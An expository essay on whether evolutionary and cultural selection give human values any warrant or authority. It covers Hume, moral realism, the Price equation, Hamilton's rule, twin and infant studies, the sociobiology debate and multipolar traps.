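# Whether competition and selection legitimately shape human values, and whether choosing values deliberately is justified

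## The question and the terms it needs

Most people care more about their own group than about outsiders. Parents put their own children first, citizens worry more about a flood at home than about a worse one abroad, and many people regard this partiality as a duty. Nobody decided that humans should have this value. Parents teach it and governments encourage it, but they build on a disposition that already existed. Evolutionary writers trace in-group loyalty, like parental care and the sense of fairness, at least partly to natural selection, and competition between groups may have strengthened it.

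Much of what people value has a history of this kind, and philosophers disagree about what follows from it. Charles Darwin made the first notable attempt at the subject in *The Descent of Man* (1871), where he derived conscience from the instincts of social animals. Herbert Spencer and other Social Darwinists then argued that progress comes through struggle, so governments should leave competition alone and stop protecting the weak. Critics such as Thomas Henry Huxley and G. E. Moore attacked this reasoning, and it was largely discredited by the early decades of the twentieth century, but the underlying questions remain. If selection and competition formed human values, does that count in favour of those values, against them, or neither? And if people can deliberately choose values for their descendants or for minds that they build, are they justified in doing so?

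### What the words mean

A *value* is something a person cares about for its own sake or treats as a standard for action, unlike a passing want. Someone who wants a drink but stays sober because her brother needs a ride home is using a value to overrule a want.

*Natural selection* is change in a population that happens because carriers of some heritable traits leave more descendants than others. *Fitness* is the expected number of descendants, or copies, that a trait's carriers leave. Small differences in fitness compound over generations. Suppose that half of a population favours its own group and half does not, that children always take after their parents, and that partial people have 2.2 surviving children for every 2 that impartial people have. After ten generations, about 72 per cent of the population is partial, even if nobody has argued for partiality or noticed it spreading. According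 to *The Trajectory of Evolution and Its Implications for Humanity*, evolution before humans worked mainly by trial and error, with no foresight or ability to plan.

Fitness does not measure goodness, and it isn't even what most people want. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Nick Bostrom (2004) points out that a man who wanted as many offspring as possible should probably give all the sperm he can to sperm banks. Few men do, because few people have any great desire for reproductive success as such. They want sex and they want to bring up children, and in the past those desires were enough to produce descendants.

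*Cultural selection is* change in a population's customs and beliefs because people copy some more than others, or because some help the groups that hold them to grow and last. Bostrom mentions the Hutterites, an Anabaptist sect who oppose birth control and see high fertility as a sign of divine blessing. By his figures, the average Hutterite woman has nine children. He contrasts them with the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, whose supporters have sworn off having children and so, whatever the merits of either creed, will have no children to teach theirs to.

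*Multipolar competition* is rivalry among several actors, none of whom can set the terms for all. Guive Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, gives the spread of farming as a case. Farming got more food out of the same land than foraging did, so farmers became more numerous and tended to win when the two fought over territory. Over thousands of years foragers moved away, died or took up farming themselves. Early farmers were worse nourished and sicker than foragers, and most people would probably not have picked this outcome if there had been some way to pick. There was none, since no one could coordinate the whole of Stone Age humanity. (Assadi's interest is in whether the same could happen again, in what he calls an evolutionary future.)

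*Deliberate value selection* is intentional action to determine which values other people, later generations or artificial minds will have. An ordinary example is a father teaching his daughter to share. Preachers, activists and some advertisers also do it.

The blog post *Intelligence or Evolution?* distinguishes the two sorts of process by whether anyone was trying to produce the outcome. This test is harder to apply to particular cases. A king who makes schoolchildren swear loyalty is choosing values on purpose. But if loyal kingdoms keep absorbing disloyal ones, loyalty may prevail across a continent without any king intending that. Markets are also hard to classify. The post counts them as undirected, while Assadi asks whether somebody set up the competition deliberately and for a purpose, as a government might. His version seems better for ethical questions, because a government that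 sets up a contest can be held responsible for its predictable effects. Either way, "no one chose it" has to mean that no one chose the overall result, even though many people made choices that contributed to it.

### Three questions inside "legitimate"

The word "legitimate" comes to this debate from politics, where it has two uses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) calls them descriptive and normative. A regime is legitimate in the descriptive sense, which owes most to the sociologist Max Weber, if its subjects believe in its authority. It is legitimate in the normative sense only if it meets some standard that justifies its power or authority. Favouring one's own group does well on the descriptive test, since most people accept it. But that acceptance does little to show that the practice is justified, because most people in many societies once accepted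 slavery.

The normative use, applied to values, covers three separate questions. The question of *warrant* is whether the way a value arose gives reason to think it correct. The question of *authority* is whether the way a value arose gives it a claim on people to follow it or leave it alone. The question of *permissibility* is whether someone may shape the values of others, and on what conditions.

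A value can meet one of these standards and fail another. Suppose that villages that fed their own people first in a famine survived, while villages without this custom died out. That history is no evidence that villagers matter more than strangers, so it gives the custom no warrant. The custom may still have some authority, because it has come through famines that no living villager remembers, and a villager who drops it after an afternoon's reflection may be throwing away something that works. Similarly, drivers in Britain have good reason to keep to the left, even though no one thinks it is the true side of the road.

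Now suppose instead that a sound argument shows strangers to matter just as much, so the villagers are mistaken. If a government slipped a drug into their water to make them impartial, it would be giving them a correct value by a means that hardly anyone would allow. In *On the abolition of man*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes the general point that even an objectively true set of values would not justify brainwashing everyone into holding them. An acceptable method can also teach a mistaken value. A mother who teaches her son to stick up for his sister does nothing wrong, even if she has no theory of why family should come first and even if the best theory turns out to be that it shouldn't.

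Political theories of legitimacy mostly assume that somebody is in charge. John Locke held that no one comes under another's political power without consenting to it. Bernard Williams thought that a state has to provide security and also justify how it provides it. Natural selection and a thousand years of rivalry among tribes cannot seek consent or answer a demand for justification. As Carlsmith notes, domination and oppression require agents on both sides. A process without an agent cannot hold power or abuse it, so "the tyranny of evolution" and "the rightful rule of evolution" are both figures of speech. Selection wronged nobody, but that does not give the values it produced any special claim to legitimacy.

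Joseph Raz's theory of authority transfers better than other political theories. Raz held that an authority is legitimate when people comply better with the reasons they already have by following its directives than by working things out for themselves. He had persons and agencies in mind, but we can also ask whether people who defer to an inherited value comply better with the reasons they already have than people who start from scratch. A defender of tradition could claim that they do.

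Legitimacy therefore means different things for a ruler, a parent and a process. A ruler's legitimacy is the right to command. A parent's concerns how she may shape her child. Consent cannot play the role here that it plays in Locke, because, as Carlsmith observes, the child does not yet have settled values for her to consult. For selection, one can only ask whether the resulting values have warrant or authority. But competition between groups works through agents. If farmers killed foragers for their land, they wronged particular people, and the fact that nobody planned the overall process does not excuse them.

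### Facts, norms and moral truth

Any argument from how a value arose to whether it is justified has to cross a gap that David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, pointed out in his *Treatise*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy* recounts his observation that moralists begin with statements joined by "is" and move without comment to statements joined by "ought", a deduction he found "altogether inconceivable". R. M. Hare and others developed this into "Hume's Law", which holds that purely factual premises never entail an evaluative conclusion. Scholars dispute whether Hume meant anything so sweeping. Some take him to deny only that strict demonstration can discover moral properties, while others take him to hold that people need feelings of approval and disapproval before they can discover virtue and vice. But it is fairly clear that, even if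 partiality to one's group spread because partial groups outgrew the others, this does not by itself show that people ought to be partial, or that they ought to stop. Whoever draws either conclusion has to defend a further premise, for instance that long survival is a sign of worth. Defining "good" as "promotes the species" does not remove the need for argument. Moore argued that one can always sensibly ask whether a thing that fits such a definition is really good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) gives the standard reply, which is that people can also sensibly wonder whether water is H2O, though it is. Moore's test therefore doesn't refute the definition, but whoever proposes the definition still has to argue for it.

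What that argument could look like depends on what moral truth is, if there is any. *Moral realism* is the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks or wants, and *anti-realism* denies this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* describes three kinds of anti-realist. Noncognitivists hold that "stealing is wrong" is neither true nor false and works more like saying "stealing!" in a disapproving tone. Error theorists think the sentence is meant to state a fact but is never true, because nothing is actually wrong; they treat morality roughly as an atheist treats religion. Non-objectivists accept moral facts but think they depend on people. The encyclopedia compares this to a diamond, which is carbon whatever anyone believes but is worth $1,000 only because people value it at that. People can know what a diamond is worth, so this kind of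 anti-realist can believe in moral knowledge and need not accept that everything is permissible. The difference between realism and anti-realism matters for warrant. If realism is true, selection may have left human beings wrong about strangers in the way that a faulty thermometer is wrong about the temperature. If realism is false, there is no independent moral truth to check a value against, but the value could still fail by a person's own standards, for example if she would give it up after learning more about the outsiders.

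### Four conclusions from one fact

From the fact that no one chose these values, people have drawn four conclusions, and they cannot all be right.

Some conclude that selection discredits human values. Partiality toward people close to us spread because it helped its carriers leave descendants, and it would have spread even if strangers mattered equally. This is a debunking argument, in which a belief loses its support because its cause has no connection to its truth. The argument concerns whether a belief is justified, and on its own it doesn't show what anyone should value instead.

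Others see the same history as a reason to endorse the values that survived it, because those values have passed the test of long competition. Bostrom calls an especially broad form of this optimism the "Panglossian view". It holds that the past success of biological, cultural and technological evolution is good reason to expect it to keep leading in desirable directions. He rejects this view, partly because the past success may have been luck. If life had died out early on 99.9 per cent of the planets where it arose, observers would still find themselves on one of the others, looking back on an unbroken run of success. A more cautious defender of inherited values can drop the optimism about the future and claim only that surviving values have enough authority to deserve some deference.

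A third group concludes that people are free to choose their values because no one chose the present ones, so there is no earlier decision to override. Carlsmith adds that undirected nature also produced smallpox and dementia, and he sees no reason to rank it above intentional choice as a source of values. He also says that people are part of nature, so leaving values to nature is less distinct from choosing them than it sounds. Bostrom argues that if unregulated evolution tends by default to eliminate the things people care about, taking control of it is the only way to avoid a long-term disaster. He thinks there is no strong reason either to believe or to disbelieve that evolution has this tendency.

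The remaining conclusion is that no one has the right to choose these values, because no one chose them in the first place. Deliberate choice can subject one person's mind to another's will, which an unchosen inheritance does not do, whatever its faults. C. S. Lewis feared this kind of control from the "conditioners" who would one day fix the values of everyone born after them.

The last two camps are like two parties arguing over land that both agree has no owner, where one says anybody may settle it and the other says nobody may fence it off. They disagree about whether a person needs a positive right to act or only the absence of a prior claim, and no discovery about how human values evolved will resolve that. An answer about warrant also doesn't provide an answer about permissibility. Someone can think group loyalty is thoroughly debunked and still deny that any government may engineer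 it away, and someone else can trust it completely and still think parents are free to teach their children otherwise.

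## How natural selection forms values

Natural selection can change what a population cares about through small differences in everyday behaviour. Suppose some parents in an ancient population worry about their babies and others are relaxed. The anxious parents check on a baby who has gone quiet, so they lose slightly fewer to cold and animals, and they raise 102 children for every 100 that the relaxed parents raise. If anxious parents tend to have anxious children, the next generation contains a slightly larger share of anxious people, even though no parent intended the change.

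### The Price equation

George Price, an American chemist and science journalist who took up evolutionary theory in London, put this process into one line in 1970:

ΔE(z) = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)

*Price's equation made clear* (Gardner, 2020) explains the equation's terms. The variable z is a parent's score on the trait, say 1 for anxious and 0 for relaxed. E is an average over all parents, so E(z) is the share who are anxious, and ΔE(z) is the change in that share over one generation. Relative fitness, w, is a parent's number of surviving children divided by the population's average, so w averages 1. Cov(w, z), the covariance of fitness and trait, measures selection. It is positive when people who score higher on the trait tend to have more children. Δz is the average score of a parent's children minus the parent's own score. E(wΔz) averages these differences, giving more weight to parents with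 more children. Gardner calls it the transmission term, and it covers every change in the average that isn't due to selection.

The equation follows from the definitions. Each parent contributes children in proportion to w, so the children's average is E(w(z + Δz)). Subtracting the parents' average, E(z), leaves E(wz) − E(z) + E(wΔz). Since w averages 1, E(wz) − E(z) equals E(wz) − E(w)E(z), which is the covariance of w and z.

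If 1 per cent of parents are anxious, the covariance is about 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.02, or 0.0002, and the share of anxious people rises from 1 per cent to 1.02 per cent. If half of them are anxious, the covariance is about 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.02, or 0.005, and the share rises by half a percentage point, because selection works fastest where people differ most. But if two in every hundred children of anxious parents turn out relaxed, the transmission term with 1 per cent of parents anxious is about −0.0002. This cancels the gain from selection, so unreliable transmission can keep a disposition like anxiety from spreading even when it helps people survive.

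Some critics call the equation empty because it is true by definition. They compare it to a footballer's statement that his team will win by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner replies that this is what a child learning football needs to know. The equation defines selection, and a forecast also requires assumptions about who has how many children.

If we assume for simplicity that the anxious keep their 2 per cent advantage indefinitely and that children always take after their parents, the ratio of anxious to relaxed people grows by a factor of 1.02 every generation. For the anxious to go from 1 per cent of the population to 99 per cent, this ratio has to rise from 1/99 to 99, a factor of 9,801. That takes about 464 generations, or roughly 11,600 years at 25 years each. Only about 7 per cent of people are anxious after the first 2,500 years, and half are after 232 generations,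 or about 5,800 years.

In real populations, a new disposition that starts with one person will probably die out by chance, even if it is useful. In a large population, its chance of eventually spreading to everyone is only about twice its advantage, or 4 per cent here. Advantages also come and go with the climate, the food supply and other people's behaviour.

### Helping relatives and partners

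Selection would favour people who look after their own children, but it is harder to see how it could favour someone who gives up food or safety for anybody else, because selfish neighbours can take the help and keep their own food. According to Gardner, biologists in the early twentieth century often overlooked this problem and assumed that traits evolved for the good of the species.

In 1964, the English biologist William Hamilton worked out one way that altruism can evolve. A gene that makes people help their relatives can spread because relatives are more likely than other people to carry copies of it. This process is called *kin selection*, and Hamilton's rule is that altruism evolves if rb > c. *The general version of Hamilton's rule* (van Veelen, 2025) defines r as the genetic relatedness between helper and recipient, b as the fitness benefit to the recipient, and c as the fitness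 cost to the helper. Relatedness is one half for full siblings and one eighth for first cousins.

Suppose a woman gives away food in a hungry winter and has, on average, 0.3 fewer surviving children as a result, while whoever gets the food has one more. If she feeds her sister, rb is 0.5, which is more than 0.3, so a disposition to do this will spread. If she feeds a cousin, rb is only 0.125 and the disposition will die out, even though the cousin gains as much as the sister would. So the rule predicts that people will care more about close relatives even when someone else needs the help just as badly.

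Biologists still disagree about how general Hamilton's rule is. Van Veelen cites one side claiming that it "almost never holds" and another claiming that it is as general as the theory of natural selection itself. He argues that the classical rule works when each act of help adds a fixed amount to fitness regardless of what others do. But if two sisters can land a heavy net only by pulling together, one sister's help is worth nothing on its own. The benefit then depends on how common helpers are, so biologists need a longer rule. Gardner shows that the same calculations can also describe selection between groups. The disagreement doesn't threaten the basic idea that altruism evolves more easily among relatives.

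Robert Trivers proposed an explanation in 1971 that also covers people who aren't related. In *reciprocal altruism*, a person helps those who return favours and stops helping those who don't. If the giver of a favour loses 1 and the receiver gains 3, two people who trade favours each gain 2 a round. A cheat who takes the first favour and returns nothing gets 3 and no further favours. If the chance of another round is always one half, the traders can expect two rounds and a gain of 4 each, which is more than the cheat gets. If the chance is one in five, they can expect 1.25 rounds and a gain of 2.5, which is less. In general, trading is better than cheating when the chance of another round is greater than the giver's loss divided by the receiver's gain. Trivers suggested that gratitude, guilt and indignation at cheats evolved because they kept such exchanges going.

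People can also leave a bad partner and find a better one. In *A Mutualistic Approach to Morality* (2013), Nicolas Baumard, Jean-Baptiste André and Dan Sperber used this process, called *partner choice*, to explain the sense of fairness. A hunter who keeps 80 per cent of every shared catch will soon be hunting alone, while one who gives 80 per cent away will have many partners but little food. If everyone has equally good alternatives, the split settles near half. If one hunter has many would-be partners and the other has none, the split is lopsided, so partner choice explains fairness among equals better than it explains concern for people who have nothing to offer. Partner choice also makes it worth caring about one's reputation, since people choose partners partly by what they have heard about them.

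### Stand-ins for fitness

As Bostrom's point about sperm banks suggests, people rarely aim at having descendants as such. The anxious parent wants the baby to be safe, and the hunter wants to be fair, or at least to seem fair. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) uses Donald Campbell's term "vicarious selectors" for such inner mechanisms. For example, a bitter taste stands in for natural selection when it makes an animal spit out a poisonous berry that would have killed it.

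Creatures can't work out how their actions affect their fitness, so they need signals to guide them instead. A mother 50,000 years ago could not have calculated whether comforting a child or digging for more roots would leave her with more great-grandchildren, but she could hear the child crying. Selection could favour responses to such signals because the signals went along with survival at the time. Heylighen infers that living things have values aimed at maximising their fitness, but his berry example supports only the weaker claim that the animal avoids bitterness, which usually meant poison.

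When conditions change, a signal that once tracked survival value can stop tracking it. A taste for sweetness led foragers to ripe fruit. It now leads people to soft drinks, and it can lead a toddler to drink antifreeze, which is sweet and poisonous. Concern for reputation made sense in a band of fifty people, where almost any witness might matter later. A traveller who tips a waiter in a town she will never revisit may be acting on the same concern, though she has nothing to gain. Love of children kept children alive, and it now also moves people to adopt a stranger's baby, or to have only one child and devote themselves to her. These parents are making a mistake by the standard of fitness, but hardly anyone thinks they are wrong about what matters.

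Selection could in principle make the stand-ins track reproduction again, but it is slow. The contraceptive pill went on sale in 1960, fewer than three generations ago. If half the population had then had a disposition with a 2 per cent reproductive advantage, about 51 per cent would have it now.

Stand-ins can also shape behaviour beyond the cases in which they were useful. *Human Values Are Contingent*, a web page from If Anyone Builds It, which campaigns against building superintelligent AI, suggests that family love, friendship and romantic love blurred together in humans into general kindness. It describes hypothetical aliens who were good at mathematics before they formed large groups. They could tell a relative who shared 50 per cent of their genes from one who shared 12.5 per cent, and so never learned to care about non-relatives. This is speculation, but it is consistent with Hamilton's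 rule. A vague urge to help whoever grew up nearby would have satisfied the rule well enough if the people nearby were mostly relatives.

### Evidence from twins

Selection requires heritable differences, and researchers look for these mainly by studying twins. Identical twins have the same genes, while fraternal twins share half on average, as *Genetics and Learning* explains. If identical twins raised together are more alike than fraternal twins raised together, researchers attribute the extra similarity to genes.

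*Temperament and Character in the Child and Adolescent Twin Study in Sweden* covers 423 identical and 408 fraternal twin pairs. On cooperativeness, a character trait close to a value, the identical twins correlated at 0.59 and the fraternal twins at 0.40. Doubling the difference between these correlations gives the genetic share of the variation between people, 0.38. This method attributes the rest of the identical twins' correlation, 0.21, to the environment that twins share, such as their home, and the remaining 0.41 of the variation to whatever makes even identical twins differ, including measurement error.

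Studies of values themselves give similar results. *Phenotypic, Genetic, and Environmental Properties of the Portrait Values Questionnaire* summarises a study by Waller and colleagues (1990) that compared twins raised together with twins raised apart. Heritability ranged from 41 per cent for interest in religious occupations to 52 per cent for religious values. PsyPost's *Twin study uncovers heritable roots of moral thinking* describes a study by Bates of 439 identical and 627 fraternal Australian twins. It found a heritability of 58 per cent for impartial beneficence, a commitment to everyone's well-being without favouring any person or group, and 42 per cent for willingness to harm some people for a greater good.

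Researchers have found genetic influences on children's values too. Knafo and Spinath tested 271 pairs of German twins aged 7 to 11 in *Genetic and environmental influences on girls' and boys' gender-typed and gender-neutral values*. Uzefovsky, Döring and Knafo-Noam tested 174 pairs of seven-year-old Israeli twins in *Values in Middle Childhood* and concluded that values form earlier than researchers had assumed.

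The family home seems to have surprisingly little influence on people's values. *Genetic and Environmental Parent-Child Transmission of Value Orientations* (Kandler et al., 2016), a study of twins and their relatives, found that children resemble their parents in values mainly because they share genes, and that most of the variation in values comes from environmental influences that family members don't share. *Beyond culture and the family* (Twito and Knafo-Noam, 2020), a review of all the published twin studies of values, discusses a possible discrepancy with the standard view that parents teach children their values.

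A heritability of 58 per cent for impartiality means that genetic differences account for 58 per cent of the variation in one population, in the conditions of the time. It doesn't mean that genes supply 58 per cent of any one person's impartiality. If every school and family taught the same values, environmental differences would shrink and heritability would rise, although nobody's genes had changed. High heritability doesn't make a value hard to change, or explain why one society's values differ from another's. The method assumes that people treat identical twins no more alike than fraternal twins in ways that affect their values. If they do treat identical twins more alike, the method overestimates the genetic contribution.

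The heritability of a value does not show that selection favoured it. People have two legs because of their genes, but differences in the number of legs come mostly from accidents, so the heritability of leg number is close to zero. Love of one's own children might also have a genetic basis but low heritability. Selection also tends to reduce the variation it acts on. If it made 99 per cent of people anxious, few differences in anxiety would remain. Twin studies can therefore show that a value has the genetic variation selection needs, but not whether selection has already shaped it.

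### Evidence from infants

If selection gave people a tendency to judge one another, it might appear before anyone has taught them much. In 2007 Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed infants a wooden shape with eyes that tried and failed to climb a hill. A helper pushed the climber up and a hinderer pushed it down. The infants could then reach for either the helper or the hinderer, and 14 of 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds reached for the helper. *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?* reports that infants also preferred the helper to a neutral character and the neutral character to the hinderer, and that Hamlin's team concluded that the ability to evaluate others is innate.

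Critics suspected that the infants just liked bouncing, because the climber bounced when it reached the top. In *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, Hamlin (2015) responded with experiments that tested bouncing against a social cue, whether the climber was looking at its goal, and argued that the social cue drove the preference. Replication has been a bigger problem. In *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020) had detailed advice from Hamlin on the procedure, but only 16 of their 32 infants reached for the helper.

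*Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* later repeated the hill experiment in a coordinated study across 37 laboratories, with usable data from 567 infants aged 5.5 to 10.5 months. About 49 per cent of infants chose the helper when the characters pushed a climber, and about 56 per cent chose the character that pushed upward when the climber was replaced by a lifeless object. Neither result differed reliably from chance, and the team concluded that the preference for helpers is weaker than earlier studies estimated, develops later, or doesn't exist.

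Newer evidence supports the other side. Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026), in *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, showed infants online puppet shows in which one rabbit returned a bear's ball and another ran off with it. Twenty-two of 24 infants looked longer at the helpful rabbit, for an average of 10.1 seconds against 6.6 for the other. But when one of the rabbits acted out of character once in five shows, only 27 of 48 infants looked longer at the nicer rabbit. Woo and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis that still finds an overall preference for helpers.

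For the hill experiment, the large replication should probably count for more than a sample of 24. Even a reliable preference for helpers wouldn't settle the matter, because an eleven-month-old has had nearly a year of people fetching things for her and could have learned that helpers are good to have around. *Infants use helping to infer the existence and strength of caring relationships* also raises the possibility that infants see helping as a sign of a close relationship, in which case they may not be judging anyone's character.

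### The sociobiology dispute

The best-known case that natural selection formed human morality is in *Sociobiology* (1975), by the American biologist E. O. Wilson. Most of the book is about other animals, but the first and last chapters extend the argument to humans. Wilson argued that natural selection built the brain's emotional centres, and that moral philosophers are consulting these centres when they think they are intuiting principles. He suggested that the time might have come for ethics to be "removed temporarily from the hands of the philosophers and biologicized". In a magazine article that year, he predicted that men would keep a disproportionate role in politics, business and science even if women had the same education and access to the professions. Later he also proposed that people choose among their evolved values.

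Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin, two of Wilson's colleagues at Harvard, signed a public letter that linked sociobiology to the ideas behind eugenics and Nazi policy. Wilson replied that they had misrepresented him and pointed out that he had warned against concluding that whatever is natural is right.

Gould and Lewontin made their scientific objection in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (1979). Spandrels are the tapering spaces left over where a dome rests on rounded arches. Those at San Marco in Venice have such good mosaics that a visitor might think the architect made the spaces to hold them. Gould and Lewontin accused biologists of making the same mistake when they divide an animal into traits, invent a use for each one, and invent another if the first fails. A trait might instead be a by-product of something else, or the result of chance.

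In one study that Gould and Lewontin discussed, a researcher put a stuffed male near two bluebird nests while the resident males were away, once before the eggs were laid and twice afterwards. The returning males attacked less each time, and the researcher concluded that males guard against rivals only while a rival could still father the chicks. Gould and Lewontin suggested that the birds had instead learned that the rival was stuffed.

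The philosopher Philip Kitcher made the most detailed critique in *Vaulting Ambition* (1985). He objected to a chain of inferences he found in Wilson, though not to evolutionary studies of animals or, in principle, of humans. The chain starts from the claim that some behaviour would maximise fitness. If nearly everyone behaves that way, the sociobiologist concludes that selection is the reason, then that the behaviour rests on genetic differences from ancestors who lacked it, and finally that changing society would do little to change it. Each step can fail. For example, people might behave alike because they all learned the same sensible behaviour, and a behaviour with a genetic basis may still change a great deal in a new environment. Kitcher also thought that because people use claims about human nature to justify how they treat each other, those claims need better evidence than claims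 about insects.

Defenders of adaptive explanation replied that a bad adaptive story discredits only that story. Ernst Mayr argued in 1983 that biologists have to try adaptive explanations first, since nobody can directly prove that a trait arose by chance. Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, the founders of evolutionary psychology, shifted the focus from behaviour to the mental mechanisms that produce it. This answers part of Kitcher's objection, because the same mechanism can produce different behaviour in different circumstances.

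They also produced testable hypotheses. With Debra Lieberman, in *The Architecture of Human Kin Detection* (2007), they reasoned that an older child can recognise a sibling by seeing their mother care for the newborn, while a younger child never saw this and has to rely on how long the two have lived together. In reports from about 600 people, time lived together predicted both favours for a sibling and disgust at the thought of incest, but mainly among people who had not seen the sibling as a newborn with their mother. This is good evidence that people evolved to use time lived together as a cue to kinship, whereas Wilson's forecast about men in politics had no comparable evidence.

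The critics were right about the standard of evidence, and some claims have since met it. The evolutionary explanation of concern for close relatives has the best support, from both theory and tests. The evolutionary explanation of reciprocity is also plausible, but the evidence for explanations of more specific values is much weaker.

### Capacities and contents

The claim that "morality evolved" can mean that selection gave people the capacity to have moral values, or that it gave them particular values. *Evolution and Value* emphasizes this difference. All humans judge conduct by some standard, and a few rules, such as those against killing and stealing, may be universal. But many standards vary between cultures and have changed over time. Darwin, for example, was horrified that Hindus burned widows.

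The geneticist Francisco Ayala, in *The Difference of Being Human: Morality* (2010), argued that the capacity for morality is biological, while moral codes develop through culture. In his view, people are moral beings because they can foresee the consequences of their actions, make value judgements and choose between alternatives. Natural selection favoured the intelligence behind these abilities, and the capacity for morality arose as a by-product.

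The speed of moral change suggests that many norms did not arise through genetic selection. Slavery went from widely accepted to almost universally condemned in about ten generations. In that time, an inherited disposition with a 2 per cent reproductive advantage would spread only from 50 to 55 per cent of a population, so genetic change of this kind can't account for abolition.

Ayala's division is probably too sharp, though. A clever psychopath can foresee consequences, rank outcomes and choose between them, but he lacks guilt and sympathy. If people need these feelings in order to have a conscience, intelligence isn't enough, and selection may have favoured the feelings directly. Feelings also favour some norms over others. A society can teach parents to share their food with strangers, but it will struggle to teach them to care no more about their own children than about anyone else's.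 Loyalty to a country is more puzzling, because a soldier may die for fifty million people who are mostly not his relatives, whom he will never meet, and who will have no chance to return the favour.

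## How competition between groups forms values

Soldiers fight for strangers partly because other people taught them to and will punish them if they don't. The Turkana, who herd cattle in northern Kenya, have no chiefs to order men into battle. But Sarah Mathew and Robert Boyd reported in 2011 that an average Turkana cattle raid involved 315 men, most of whom were not close relatives, and that fighting with other ethnic groups caused about half of all deaths among Turkana men. Neighbours punish men who show cowardice. A people with this custom can raise more fighters than a people without it, so the custom may spread even though it endangers the men who follow it.

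### How customs pass on and spread

A custom like this doesn't need a gene of its own. Richerson (2003) defines culture as information that people acquire by imitation or teaching and store in their brains or in books. Selection can act on culture much as it acts on genes, because people differ in what they learn and pass some of it on. But customs can change much faster than genes, because people can learn a custom from anyone and drop it later, while they get their genes only from their parents.

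Human children are unusually faithful copiers. When an adult shows them how to get a reward out of a box, they tend to repeat every step, including the pointless ones, while chimpanzees tend to copy only the steps that produce the food. Copying everything lets children learn practices whose purpose neither they nor their teachers understand. In a talk for Edge, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich says that people also prefer to copy those with prestige and those who have shown that they mean what they teach. A priest who only praises the gods might be lying, but if he gives away a large sum or goes through a painful initiation, he probably believes in them, and onlookers become more likely to believe too.

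One group's customs can displace another's through conquest, faster growth, imitation or migration. The Comanche of the North American plains took captives, and the captives' families became Comanche after a generation or two. The Hutterites grow by having many children. Japan's government after 1868 copied European armies and constitutions because it feared the countries that had them. About three million East Germans moved west before their government built the Berlin Wall in 1961, and their children grew up with West German customs.

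We can infer different things about values depending on how they spread. If a conquered people takes on new values, this may show only that the conquerors were stronger. If people copy or join another group, they at least preferred something about it, though they may have wanted its wages or rifles and picked up its values along the way. People also seldom copy a whole culture. Carlos Santana and colleagues made this point in 2016 about religious syncretism, in which converts combine a new religion with parts of their old one. The success of the missionaries' society might explain why people converted, but not which of their old beliefs they kept.

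### Sharers and non-sharers

Competition between groups can favour a trait even as it becomes less common within every group. Suppose one group of 100 people has 80 sharers and another group of 100 has 20. Everyone leaves 1 descendant plus a bonus equal to the proportion of sharers in their group, because everyone eats what the sharers give away. Sharers leave 0.2 fewer descendants because they give up some of their own food.

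| | First group | Second group | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharers at the start | 80 of 100 (80%) | 20 of 100 (20%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| Descendants per sharer | 1.6 | 1.0 | |
| Descendants per non-sharer | 1.8 | 1.2 | |
| Sharers one generation later | 128 of 164 (78%) | 20 of 116 (17%) | 148 of 280 (53%) |

Sharers do worse than their neighbours in both groups, but their proportion of the whole population rises because the first group grows by 64 per cent and the second by only 16 per cent. The Price equation separates the two effects. The difference in growth between the groups raises the sharers' proportion by 5.1 percentage points, and their losses within the groups lower it by 2.3.

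This gain is temporary if the groups never mix or split and everyone keeps following the same rule. Sharers peak at about 60 per cent of the population after five generations. By then most people belong to the first group, where the proportion of sharers is still falling, so sharers drop below half of the whole population in the eleventh generation and keep declining. Sharing lasts only if something keeps the groups different from each other and stops non-sharers from taking over the generous groups.

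Biologists in the second half of the twentieth century concluded that genes rarely meet this condition. ASU News' *Is human cooperativity an outcome of competition between cultural groups?* (2020) explains that migration makes neighbouring groups genetically similar, which leaves little for selection between them to act on. Migration erodes cultural differences less, because migrants can learn the customs of the people they join. Adrian Bell, Peter Richerson and Richard McElreath estimated in 2009 that neighbouring populations differ about ten times as much in culture as in genes. Carla Handley and Mathew, whose research ASU News describes, studied 759 people from four herding peoples in Kenya. Participants were more willing to cooperate with outsiders whose norms resembled their own, as we would expect if cooperation evolved through competition between cultures.

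Punishment can stop non-sharers from taking over. If the first group imposes a penalty of 0.3 on each non-sharer, a non-sharer leaves 1.5 descendants and a sharer leaves 1.6, so sharing now wins inside the group as well. (Somebody has to do the punishing, but this costs little when there are few people to punish.)

Punishment can keep almost any norm in place. In his essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander imagines an extreme case, a country where everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day and must unite to kill anyone who refuses, objects or fails to enforce the rules. Every citizen hates the system, but nobody can safely be the first to stop. Neighbours without such rules would presumably soon conquer the country. But competition between groups removes a bad norm only if the norm weakens the group, so one that made a country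 stronger and its citizens miserable could last for a very long time.

### The multipolar trap

Alexander's main subject is the *multipolar trap*, a situation in which each actor gives up something all of them value because those who keep it are outcompeted. One of his examples is a lake with a thousand fish farms. Each farm would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but the waste from each farm costs every farm on the lake $1 a month. A filter that removes a farm's waste costs $300 a month to run. The table shows the monthly profit of one farmer, Steve.

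| | Everyone else runs a filter | Nobody else runs a filter |
|---|---|---|
| Steve runs a filter | $700 | −$299 |
| Steve runs no filter | $999 | $0 |

Steve earns $299 more without a filter, whatever the others do. The same is true of every other farmer, so they all disconnect their filters and earn nothing, when they could have earned $700 each by keeping them. Game theorists call this outcome a Nash equilibrium, meaning that nobody can do better by changing course alone. Ronn, in *Darwinian Traps and Existential Risks*, finds the same structure in cod fishing on the Grand Banks, off Newfoundland, where overfishing caused the cod population to collapse.

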